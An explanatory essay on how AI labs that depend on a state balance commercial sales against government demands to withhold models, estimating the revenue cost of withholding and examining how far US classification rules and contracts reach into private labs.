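# Commercial deployment against state secrecy in a government-backed AI lab

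## What a government-backed AI lab is and what a state may want withheld

A company that builds AI with a state's money or permission needs paying customers for its best models, but the state may want to keep one of those models off the market, such as one that finds unknown flaws in other people's software. This happened on a small scale in the United States in June 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and at the Trump administration's request offered it only to customers the administration approved. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*), but it complied because it expected to sell the model more widely within weeks.

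GPT-5.6 Sol was at that point a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models. States take an interest in such models because of their strategic capabilities, meaning things a model can do that a state believes give it a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Withholding means keeping a model, one of its capabilities or knowledge about it from some or all customers. A few weeks of withholding is a nuisance to a large company, but the problem is harder when a lab depends on a state for years and the state wants the lab's strongest work withheld for just as long.

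### How a state backs a lab

A government-backed AI lab is a company that develops AI and relies on a state for contracts, capital, computing power, land or permission, whether or not the state owns any of the company. This wide definition covers ties that differ a lot in strength.

The weakest form of government backing is an ordinary purchase. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that US agencies got access to GPT-5.6 in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, the product OpenAI sells to businesses. A state that buys this way is one customer among many, and the purchase gives it no say over what the others may buy.

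Contracts for the state's own purposes involve AI labs more closely with government. In July 2025 four American AI companies signed contracts of up to $200 million each with the Department of Defense, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. One of them was Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, which had already put its Claude models on classified government networks. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* reports that when OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, it also agreed to place its own engineers alongside government personnel.

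Permission costs the state almost nothing to give and may bind the lab more tightly than any other form of backing. An executive order of June 2026 set up a review of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order describes participation as voluntary, but the administration had other means of pressure. That same month it used export controls, rules that require a licence before technology reaches foreigners, against Anthropic. According to *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a critical commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has since indicated that the administration would probably do so again to a company that does not "cooperate". So a lab that has never taken public money can still depend on the state, and on this measure every American frontier lab is government-backed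 to some degree. "Backing" may be an odd word for this, but a firm that needs a permit has much the same reason to give way over withholding as a firm that needs public money.

State backing through capital, computing power or ownership is more common outside the United States. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, lists several national and regional projects: Latam-GPT, announced by Chile's president in February 2026 and linked to Latin America's first supercomputing centre; SEA-LION in Southeast Asia; and Falcon and HUMAIN in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up HUMAIN. In Britain, a group of firms including the arms maker BAE Systems is designing what it calls a fully sovereign frontier model. Most countries that take this approach accept some lag behind the leading American systems. The US government took a 10% stake in the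 chipmaker Intel in 2025, and officials have talked of doing something similar with AI labs.

The leading Western labs are still private companies that earn their money mainly from commercial customers. "Private" here means that no state owns them; Anthropic has traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, and more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). If the Pentagon had paid out the entire $200 million of its contract within those six months, it would have made up about 1.2% of that revenue. The proportion is smaller still for OpenAI, whose annualised revenue (recent revenue multiplied up to a full year) is $50 billion, according to a source's claim to Reuters relayed in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3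 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). One contract is a crude measure of a government's total spending with a lab, but that total would have to be dozens of times larger to rival commercial revenue.

Control of Anthropic is also private. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share, and a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board.

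No frontier lab is known to have relied entirely on state funding and sold nothing. Evidence about such a lab therefore has to come from the American interventions of 2026, in which the labs stayed commercial, and from older industries where states kept private technology secret, such as uranium enrichment and cryptography.

### What a state can ask a lab to keep back

The most obvious thing a state may want withheld is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because whoever holds them can run the model. A lab that lets anyone download the weights, making the model "open-weight", cannot take them back. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose low-cost model shook technology markets in early 2025, built its reputation on open-weight releases, and in December 2026 it set out the conditions under which it would stop making them. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek sets limits on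 open-source models*, the policy applies when a model matches or beats the world's best in any of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and escape from human control. DeepSeek may not release such a model for public download unless its own assessment documents a margin of safety.

A state may want only one of a model's capabilities withheld. Early in 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding software flaws that malicious hackers could exploit, and official concern grew from there. The same kind of model also drafts letters and tidies spreadsheets, which no intelligence agency needs to keep secret. If the lab can separate flaw-finding from the model's other capabilities, it can still sell a great deal.

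Training methods are the techniques a lab uses to turn data and computing power into a good set of weights. They are harder to keep secret than the weights because much of the knowledge is held by employees, who publish papers and change jobs. A rival that learns the methods and has enough chips can train its own weights, so a state that protects only the weights delays that rival only by the time its training takes.

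A state may also want to withhold knowledge about a model, most obviously its test results. The US government's own testing centre, a small division of the Commerce Department, stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems, and in August 2026 Congress began to ask why. The White House gave the Associated Press no specific answer (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The centre has $10 million a year and no permanent head, so either secrecy or neglect could explain the halt.

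A model's discoveries are a separate matter, because the lab can keep them secret and still sell the model. In December 2026 US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed to them "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

Finally, a state might want nobody to know that a model exists. The June executive order hints faintly at this. As RUSI reads it, the government sees certain models before any other partner does, and a classified threshold determines which ones. The framework for these reviews was still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers as an open question. There is no confirmed case of a state hiding a frontier model altogether, but successful hiding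 would prevent confirmation.

### Selling a model without handing it over

Partial withholding is possible because most customers of OpenAI or Anthropic never possess the model. The weights stay on computers run by the lab or a cloud company. A customer, or a customer's program, sends a request to those computers, which run the model and send back the answer. This is called hosted access. Anthropic charges mostly by use, and 48% of its revenue between January and September 2026 came through cloud providers, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026).

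Every request therefore passes through machines on the seller's side of the counter. The seller can refuse an account, or check a request and block the answer. It can give one customer a version with the safeguards loosened and everyone else the strict version, from the same weights. And it can change its mind next week. Anthropic leaned on exactly this flexibility in an October 2026 letter to California's governor, in which it opposed any duty to build a switch that shuts down a whole model and argued for narrower measures, such as cutting off a particular customer. (CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* has the details.)

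An open-weight model offers none of these controls. Anyone who downloads it can run it without the developer's filters, which is presumably why DeepSeek says it will test models meant for download with its online service's filters removed.

But a seller that hosts its models can only sort customers it can identify. When the June order required Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals, the company switched both models off for everybody because it had no way to identify those users in time.

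A government that buys hosted access does not hold the weights either, which states may dislike. Under OpenAI's February deal with the Pentagon, the models run only in the cloud, not on board weapons or other equipment in the field, and OpenAI builds its own technical safeguards into them. The supplier therefore keeps some control over the product after the sale. A defence ministry that cannot accept this will ask for the weights, which an ordinary customer would not do.

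### Three motives

States have three different reasons for wanting something withheld. Officials often confuse them, even though the remedy for one can be useless for another.

The first concern is that someone, such as a criminal or a lone fanatic, will misuse the model to break into a hospital's computers or design a pathogen. The lab can respond to this with safeguards while still selling its product to the public. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale describes strict guardrails and trusted-access programmes, which let vetted users do what the public version refuses, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). In late June the government let Mythos 5, the later version of the model that had caused the alarm, back into use for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Safeguards are imperfect, since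 users find jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past the filter. But a better filter is at least the right kind of response. The state and the lab both want a product that harms nobody, and they can negotiate how good the filter has to be.

To deny a model to rivals, a state needs a way to sort customers by nationality or location, as in the June order that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Filtering questions helps little, because an engineer working for a rival state may ask innocent ones about chip design or logistics, and the answers are still valuable to that state. Domestic sales can continue if the sorting works, but foreign sales cannot, even to allies. RUSI points out that allies learned in June that they could lose a frontier model overnight.

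Wanting sole use of a capability is the one motive for secrecy that no safeguard can satisfy, because even responsible customers of a public product could end the state's advantage. After the encryption discoveries described earlier, the National Security Agency, which both breaks codes and protects American ones, told operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes its warning that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. If an agency had instead wanted to use such a discovery to read other countries' messages, the method would have stayed useful only while its targets did not know about it and had not changed their systems. A bank could then threaten the agency's advantage simply by asking the model to check its own encryption, finding the weakness and repairing it.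 Similarly, a software flaw is useful to a spy only until somebody fixes it.

Of a state's motives for secrecy, reserving a capability for its own use is by far the most expensive for a lab, because the state becomes the only buyer. If the state wants to prevent misuse, the lab may lose some features and customers, and if it wants to deny the capability to rivals, the lab may lose its foreign market.

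An outsider often cannot tell which motive a state is acting on. The 30-day review in the June order looks like a check against misuse, and O'Brien describes it as a vetting of national security risks. RUSI stresses that the review also gives the US government an exclusive early look, on criteria nobody else can see, and both descriptions can be true.

### What would count as settling it

When safeguards are not enough, a state can use three remedies, alone or together. Classification is a legal status that makes unauthorised disclosure of information punishable. An exclusivity clause is a contract term that forbids the seller to supply others for a given period, use or territory. Compensation is payment for sales the state has prevented. A state can also use tools that need neither the lab's agreement nor any payment, as the United States did with its 2026 export order. Approved-customer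 lists and state shareholdings fall between those tools and the three remedies.

An arrangement resolves the conflict if both sides keep to it and the lab retains the means to stay at the frontier, but both conditions are hard to meet.

Anthropic and the Pentagon signed a contract in July 2025. By February 2026 they had fallen out over two uses the company wanted to exclude, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the lawsuits that followed had mixed results. The dispute was about what the state could do with the model, not who else could buy it, but it shows how little a contract settles when either party would rather walk away. Anthropic stayed at the frontier throughout because it had commercial revenue, and a lab without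 that revenue would have fared much worse.

To stay at the frontier, a lab mostly needs computing power, which it must pay for whether or not it is allowed to sell. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The same article cites a New York Times tally of agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of them conditional. The company has to book much of this capacity years in advance, before it knows how much its customers will use. A state that closes off a large part of the market must replace the lost revenue, or the lab will fall behind its competitors. The state would then lose too, because the capability it kept for itself would soon be outdated and openly sold by other companies.

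## What withholding costs the lab and gains the state

A lab that withholds a model loses sales, and the harm depends on how much the lab has already promised to spend. The state gains an advantage that lasts until other developers catch up. Both the loss and the gain can be roughly expressed in money, and after a few months the loss outweighs the gain.

### Why a lab has to sell

Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. It had also signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, and it expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its current annualised revenue. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) mentions another $150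 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements with no fixed sum.

Many of these sums are fixed. As the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the October prospectus commits Anthropic to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage". Some deals are more flexible. In *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, Muppidi and Hirsch describe a lease of SpaceX's computing power that Anthropic can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice.

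Anthropic's customers have mostly made no such promises. Five of them provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many can cut their spending at any time. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the cloud commitments will squeeze margins if demand slows. An order to withhold a model would act like a sudden fall in demand, but the lab could not win customers back by cutting prices.

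OpenAI is more exposed because it has about $750 billion of computing commitments through the end of the decade, and its annual revenue run rate of $50 billion did not grow in October or November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). If the commitments were spread evenly over the four remaining years, they would cost more than three times the current run rate each year.

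Investors also expect growth. Anthropic reached a valuation of $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Analysts expect its revenue to rise from $54.6 billion in 2026 to $126.9 billion in 2027, reports *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investor site. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that the company will eventually need even more, hundreds of billions of dollars a year, to recoup its spending on computing. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose. That gives its directors some room to turn down sales, but doing so would not lower the computing bill.

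Anthropic and OpenAI each have enough money to survive a delay of a few months. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, before its share sale, and OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September.

No government is close to buying enough to replace the lost customers, though one could in principle. Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint. That share might be higher if the president had not told agencies to drop the company in February, but the Pentagon's four 2025 contracts are together worth at most $800 million, which Anthropic now earns in less than four days.

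### How long a lead lasts

A lab earns most from a model while that model is the best available. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal chart that compares business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's share rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 came out in September, then fell to the mid-30s by early December. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch easily between companies' models, so the chart probably exaggerates how quickly ordinary companies change supplier. Still, OpenAI's total sales followed a similar course, surging after GPT-6 and stalling when its successor, GPT-6.2, had a cooler reception.

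Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter after more than doubling in the second, and thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's.

How soon a rival country could have the same capability matters more to a state. Open-weight models give a rough measure, because any government can download and run them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old. It also measures general ability, and a specialised skill such as finding software flaws could take longer to copy. DeepSeek's new limits on releasing dangerous models may lengthen the gap for the capabilities that states care about most. Four months is a reasonable working figure, and it slightly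 favours the case for secrecy.

### What a delay costs the lab

A simple estimate of the lab's loss is its annual revenue, times the share of that revenue that depends on the newest model, times the length of the delay in years. Anthropic's revenue run rate at the end of July was above $65 billion, according to a single unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). If 20% of that depends on the newest model, a delay costs the lab $13 billion a year in revenue. An 18-day delay, the length of the shutdown in June, costs about $0.64 billion, and a six-month delay costs $6.5 billion.

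The 20% is an assumption, and the result moves in proportion to it. At a run rate of $65 billion, the loss in billions of dollars comes to:

| Share that depends on the new model | 18 days | Four months | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 13 |
| 40% | 1.28 | 8.7 | 13 | 26 |

Two pieces of evidence suggest that a lab loses about 20% of its revenue by withholding a model that has been on sale for some time. The first is the price of Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's most capable model. According to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), Anthropic charged $50 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, twice the price of its next model down, Opus. If the withheld model would have brought in 40% of revenue, and every customer gave the same work to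 Opus instead, the lab would lose half of that money, or 20% of its revenue.

The other example is OpenAI's autumn. A lab whose new model disappoints is in a similar position to one that is not allowed to sell its new model, because customers keep using what they had. OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. That outlook may have been too optimistic, though, and the comparison comes from one unnamed person.

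The June shutdown itself probably cost Anthropic much less than $0.64 billion. The company's run rate had just passed $47 billion in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, and Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the order arrived. Subscribers were also getting it at no extra charge until 22 June. If 5% of revenue depended on the model, the loss was about $0.12 billion. FutureSearch, which forecasts company finances, rebuilt its financial model of Anthropic during the shutdown and kept its central estimate of the May 2027 run rate at $93 billion. Anthropic's older models were still on sale, and its popular programming tool ran on them.

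FutureSearch did see a greater risk of bad outcomes. Its estimated chance of a share sale by late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%, and the low end of its range for the company's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. Most of the decline reversed once the government lifted the order. The company listed at about twice FutureSearch's central valuation, so the size of these shifts deserves little trust. The direction makes sense, though, because investors had learned that the government could switch off the company's best product at short notice.

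A fuller estimate must subtract the expenses a lab avoids by selling less. A lab with too much computing capacity saves almost nothing by serving fewer customers, because it has already committed to pay for that capacity, but a lab with too little can rent less. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. If Anthropic had been unable to sell its newest model that summer, it could have avoided part of that expense.

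Customers who leave and do not return are harder to estimate, and losing them can cost more than the delay. If a tenth of the affected revenue goes to a competitor for a year, Anthropic loses another $1.3 billion under the earlier assumptions. That brings the cost of an 18-day shutdown to about $1.9 billion, three times the simple estimate. A six-month shutdown would drive away more customers, and if 30% of the affected revenue stayed away for a year, the total would be $10.4 billion.

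Large customers can leave quickly. In June the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, about three months after cutting ties with the company (Fortune, 2026). The claim may be inflated, because the Pentagon left for political reasons and wanted to advertise how easy leaving had been. But Anthropic's five biggest customers each provide about 5% of its revenue on average, or $3.25 billion a year at the July run rate. Losing one of them for a year would cost about five times as much as the 18 days did on the simple estimate.

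These figures also leave out growth. By September 2026, Anthropic's customers were spending about $900 for every $100 they had spent a year earlier, counting those who cut back or left. Losing a customer early in that growth costs the lab far more than the current bill suggests.

### What secrecy gains the state

The state's gain is easier to describe than to measure. Suppose that sole use of a capability is worth a fixed amount to the state every month until a rival gets it. With a four-month lead, two months of withholding are worth two monthly benefits and four months are worth four. A year is also worth four, because the rival has the capability for the remaining eight months.

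No government publishes a figure for the monthly benefit of withholding, and it must vary enormously. A method for reading another country's messages might be worth billions of dollars in a crisis. A model that is slightly better at planning supply routes might be worth very little, especially if the ministry takes a year to start using it. A state that is slow to use what it withholds can lose its whole lead before it gets any benefit.

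The harm secrecy does to people at home should also be subtracted from the state's gain. A model that finds software flaws would help hospitals and power companies repair their systems. If the state keeps the model secret, they stay vulnerable to any rival who develops the same skill. Companies and private users lose too, since a customer who pays $50 for a piece of work usually expects it to be worth more than that. None of these groups take part when a state and a lab agree on terms, so an arrangement that suits both sides can still leave the country worse off.

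The state's gain from withholding depends on how far the labs it can restrain are, as a group, ahead of the best lab it cannot restrain. In June 2026 the order applied only to Anthropic, and OpenAI kept selling. If a state restrains one lab while a domestic competitor sells something just as good, the restrained lab bears the cost and the state gains nothing.

### When both would accept a price

The lab will accept a payment for withholding only if it covers the lab's loss, and the state will pay no more than it gains. They can therefore agree on a price only if the state gains at least as much as the lab loses.

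On the earlier assumptions the lab loses $13 billion a year, or about $1.1 billion a month. While the lead lasts, each side's total grows with time, so a price exists whenever the monthly benefit to the state is above $1.1 billion. After the lead has gone, the lab's loss keeps rising while the state's gain has stopped. For a withholding period *D* that is longer than the lead *L*, a price exists only if

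*b* × *L* ≥ *c* × *D*

where *b* is the state's monthly benefit and *c* is the lab's monthly loss. With a four-month lead, six months of withholding needs a benefit of at least $1.6 billion a month. A year needs $3.25 billion and two years needs $6.5 billion.

Long withholding is even harder to justify than this suggests, because the lab's monthly loss grows once competitors catch up. During the lead, customers who cannot have the new model have no better alternative, so they use the lab's older one and the lab keeps some of the revenue. After that, they can buy an equal model elsewhere. If the lab's loss then doubles from 20% of revenue to 40%, a year of withholding costs $21.7 billion, and the state's benefit in each of the four useful months has to be at least $5.4 billion to cover that.

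A state that benefits greatly from each month of withholding could afford to pay for a year of it, but it would be wasting money. Both sides would do better to agree on four months and share the savings.

In practice, leads tend to fade as rivals copy a capability part by part. Suppose the monthly benefit of secrecy shrinks steadily, by a little over a fifth each month, so that its total over all time is four times its starting monthly rate. The state should then end secrecy once another month is worth less to it than that month costs the lab. This happens after 4 × ln(*b*/*c*) months, where ln is the natural logarithm, *b* is now the starting benefit and *c* is the lab's monthly loss. If the benefit starts at twice the lab's loss, secrecy should end after about 2.8 months. If it starts at ten times the loss, secrecy should end after a little over nine months. To justify a twelfth month,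 the benefit would have to start at about twenty times the loss, or nearly $22 billion a month.

There is an obvious objection to all this, which is that a state does not have to buy what it can order. A lab that refuses an offer may find itself under an export order with no payment at all. If it puts the chance of that at one half, it will accept half of its loss, since that is what refusing would cost it on average. But the state will pay less as well. It has the same even chance of getting the capability for nothing, so half of its gain is the most that an agreement is worth to it. The threat lowers the price without making a deal possible where none existed before. (Whether the lab could recover money in court afterwards is a legal question, and a good chance of that would push the price back up.)

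The threat does change the state's behaviour when no deal is worth making. Requiring the state to pay is useful partly because it forces the state to decide whether a year of secrecy is worth $13 billion. An official who can order secrecy without paying has less reason to consider this, because the loss falls on the lab and its customers.

The state and the lab may fail to agree on terms even if both want a deal. The state may have classified its plans for the capability, and the lab, which knows its finances better than the state does, has a strong incentive to exaggerate its losses.

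### What lost revenue does to the next model

So far we have treated the length of the lead as fixed, but withholding a model also shortens it, because the lab has less money to spend on its next one.

Suppose, as a rough approximation, that a lab's progress is proportional to its spending and that losing 20% of its revenue makes it spend 20% less. It would fall behind its own schedule by a fifth of a month every month. Four months of withholding would set it back 0.8 of a month, and a four-month lead would disappear after 20 months. With a 40% loss, the lead would last 10 months.

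The effect is probably slower at first. Anthropic could cover the missing $13 billion a year from its cash for several years. Research also tends to have diminishing returns, so a fifth less computing power slows progress by less than a fifth. The lab has already paid for the capacity that would have served customers, and it can use some of it for training instead. It can also keep using a withheld model internally. According to thezvi, Anthropic's business plan centers on using its models to speed up its own research, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A state that stops sales but allows internal use does not interfere with that part of the plan.

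The more immediate danger is that investors lose confidence. OpenAI reportedly cut its latest funding round by $10 billion and accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion after its revenue turned out to be about $50 billion, not the $70 billion that had been circulating. This happened even though no government had stopped it from selling anything. A lab facing an open-ended order would have to raise money on worse terms while its competitors were signing up the customers it had turned away.

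Over a few months the lab's savings can hide most of the effect, but over two or three years they cannot.

### Locking down the labs or selling widely

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought the leading labs were on course to build the most important military technology in the world, but protected it about as well as an ordinary start-up protects its plans. In his view, China's easiest way to catch up was to steal the weights and the training methods. He wanted data centres cut off from the internet, security clearances for staff, and eventually a government-led project, which he expected by 2027 or 2028. His main argument for protecting the lead was safety. He thought a country with a lead of a year or two, rather than two months, would have time to slow down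 and check its systems.

Aschenbrenner was mostly worried about theft. A lab can guard its weights closely while selling hosted access to the model, so his case for security does not depend on withholding anything from customers. But sales can also leak a capability, because rivals can collect a model's answers and train their own model on them, a practice known as distillation. FutureSearch cites a press report that suspicion of Chinese labs doing this led to the June order.

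Keeping a model secret has become far more expensive since 2024. Anthropic's revenue that year was $386 million, so withholding a model that brought in a fifth of it would have cost about $39 million over six months. A single defence contract could have covered that several times over. By the summer of 2026, the same six months would have cost $6.5 billion.

One argument for selling widely is that a foreign ministry or hospital that cannot get an American model will use something else, quite possibly a Chinese open-weight model that it can download for free. Once it has built its systems around that model, it has little reason to switch. Sales abroad also help pay for the next American model. The American government adopted this view in an executive order of July 2025, which set up a programme to export American AI. Groups of companies assemble packages of chips, models and applications for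 foreign buyers, and the government helps promote them. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

In November 2026 the administration was planning to name more than two dozen companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, as AI "national champions" to help them expand overseas against Chinese competitors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. Reuters could not verify the report.

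The two camps disagree partly about values and partly about whether selling a model shortens the lead more than withholding it does. On the crude assumptions above, four months of withholding sets the lab back by 0.8 of a month of progress, or about 24 days. Withholding protects the lead if distillation and other leaks from sales would help rivals catch up by more than that, and shortens it if they would help by less. Nobody has published a good measurement of either effect. The answer probably also depends on the capability, since a rival can copy a style of reasoning from a model's answers much more easily than a skill that customers seldom use.

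The American government holds both views at once, sometimes within a single department. The Commerce Department issued the June order against Anthropic and also writes the rules for the export programme. The Pentagon considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, yet by November the company was a prospective national champion. The programme gives the state another hold on the labs. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026) reports that the department's rules make federal help conditional. A lab that comes to rely on that help for its foreign sales will find it harder to refuse when the state asks it to withhold something.

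Exporting older models and keeping the newest at home is a workable compromise if the older models are still better than what foreign buyers could get elsewhere. With a lead of only about four months, a model that is one generation old may be no better than one anybody can download for free, and the buyer would have to pay for it. After June, a ministry choosing a supplier for the next ten years will also want to know whether Washington can switch the product off, a risk it can avoid by running a free model on its own computers.

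## Classification: how far it reaches into a private lab

States usually rely on classification to stop people who know about a withheld capability from telling others. American classification mainly protects the government's own secrets. It covers a private lab's work if the government pays for that work or if the work concerns nuclear weapons. Otherwise, officials have little control over what a company discovers with its own money.

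### What officials may classify

The rules for most American secrets come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has the authority to classify.
- The government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had somebody else produce it.
- The subject is on a list that includes weapons, intelligence, cryptology, the weaknesses of important systems, and science and technology that bear on national security.
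- The official expects that disclosure would damage national security, and can describe the damage.

A model that finds unknown software flaws would easily meet the subject and damage conditions for classification. But a lab that trains such a model with money from customers and investors has not produced it for the government, and the government neither owns nor controls it. A 2010 Congressional Research Service report, *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, describes the aim of the classification system as keeping "government-held information" from people who might use it to harm the country.

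Officials may classify a collection of public facts that reveal something new when combined, which sounds a lot like training a model on the public internet. But the collection must meet the same four conditions, so the ownership problem remains. The order also forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition, or to classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify information, they must leave it unclassified.

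The encryption discoveries of December 2026 show how this could matter. If a lab's model finds a weakness in a widely used cipher and the lab reports it to the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency can classify its own analysis of the weakness and anything it plans to do with it. Its authority over the lab's notes is less clear, because the lab made the discovery itself. A government lawyer might argue that the discovery came under government control when the agency received a copy. If courts accepted that, a company could lose the right to discuss anything it reported, and companies would report less.

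If a lab that is a government contractor, grantee or licence holder produces information it believes needs classifying, it must protect the information and send it promptly to the relevant agency, which then has 30 days to decide. Because this duty depends on the lab's own belief, a lab that wants to publish has a reason not to examine the question closely. The condition on ownership still applies, so an agency cannot classify a company's self-funded model just because the company also sells the agency a chatbot.

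Classification periods are a poor fit for AI. The official who classifies something must set a date or event that ends the secrecy. If the official can't identify an earlier date, the standard period is ten years, and it can be as long as 25. Ten years is thirty times the four-month lead assumed in the last section. An official could choose four months but has little reason to, because nobody gets into trouble for keeping an out-of-date model secret.

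The order also has little force against outsiders. Quist (2002) explains in *Security Classification of Information* that such an order generally binds only executive agencies, and that people who breach it face reprimands or the loss of their jobs. Those penalties have little effect on a private-lab researcher who has no government job, holds no clearance and has never received a government secret. Criminal penalties come from separate laws, such as the Espionage Act.

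### What a contract adds

Most labs that handle government secrets have agreed to do so. A contract for classified work brings the lab's output under the classification order, because the lab now produces information for the government. The contract also changes how the lab has to operate.

Staff who see classified information need security clearances, which the government normally gives only to American citizens after an investigation. The company needs a clearance too, and its staff can do classified work only in buildings and on computers that the government has approved. If the lab runs its model on a classified network, it must also follow the rules for that network. In June 2026 the president revived a committee that can issue binding security directives to the operators of such systems. *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems* (Hernandez,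 2026) reports that the NSA's director will lead the committee. The NSA may therefore want to use a lab's model while also helping decide how the lab must secure it.

The government also examines foreign ownership. A foreign pension fund with a few shares is of little concern, but the government may refuse a clearance if a foreign investor could influence the company's decisions. The company can sometimes solve this by giving cleared American directors sole charge of its classified business. A lab that has raised billions from a Gulf sovereign wealth fund would have to negotiate a solution, and the investment could make it harder to work for the US government.

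These burdens fall on the part of the lab that does classified work. The rest can still hire foreigners and sell to the public, though splitting a lab affects staff and publishing, as a later section describes.

A contract can restrict much more than classification does, because the two sides can agree to almost any terms. The Congressional Research Service, in *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls*, describes a policy under which federally funded university research is either classified or unrestricted. Since the September 2001 attacks, agencies have increasingly restricted unclassified research through labels for sensitive information and contract clauses. A lab's contract could likewise stop it from publishing unclassified results.

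The Institute for Law & AI suggests in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that the government could put a clause in its contracts barring the contractor from publishing any sufficiently advanced model before a safety review, even a model the government had not paid for. A company could avoid the clause by giving up federal money, which would be easy for Anthropic but close to impossible for a lab that depends on public contracts.

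The government can also create secrets about a model it does not own. The June 2026 executive order on AI told agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". The agency produces the test and the results, so it can classify both. A lab might then sell a model to millions of people while the government holds a secret report on what the model can do. If the lab's cleared staff see the report, they cannot tell customers or uncleared colleagues about it.

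Secrecy here is partly a choice. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long made public the thresholds that matter to companies, such as encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She wants the same for AI. Semafor's *View*, a column more sympathetic to the White House, argues that early access to new models could help the government with offensive hacking, which it would want to keep private anyway. That explains why the results might be secret, but it is a weaker reason for hiding the threshold, since a lab has to know whether its model is covered.

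### Restricted Data

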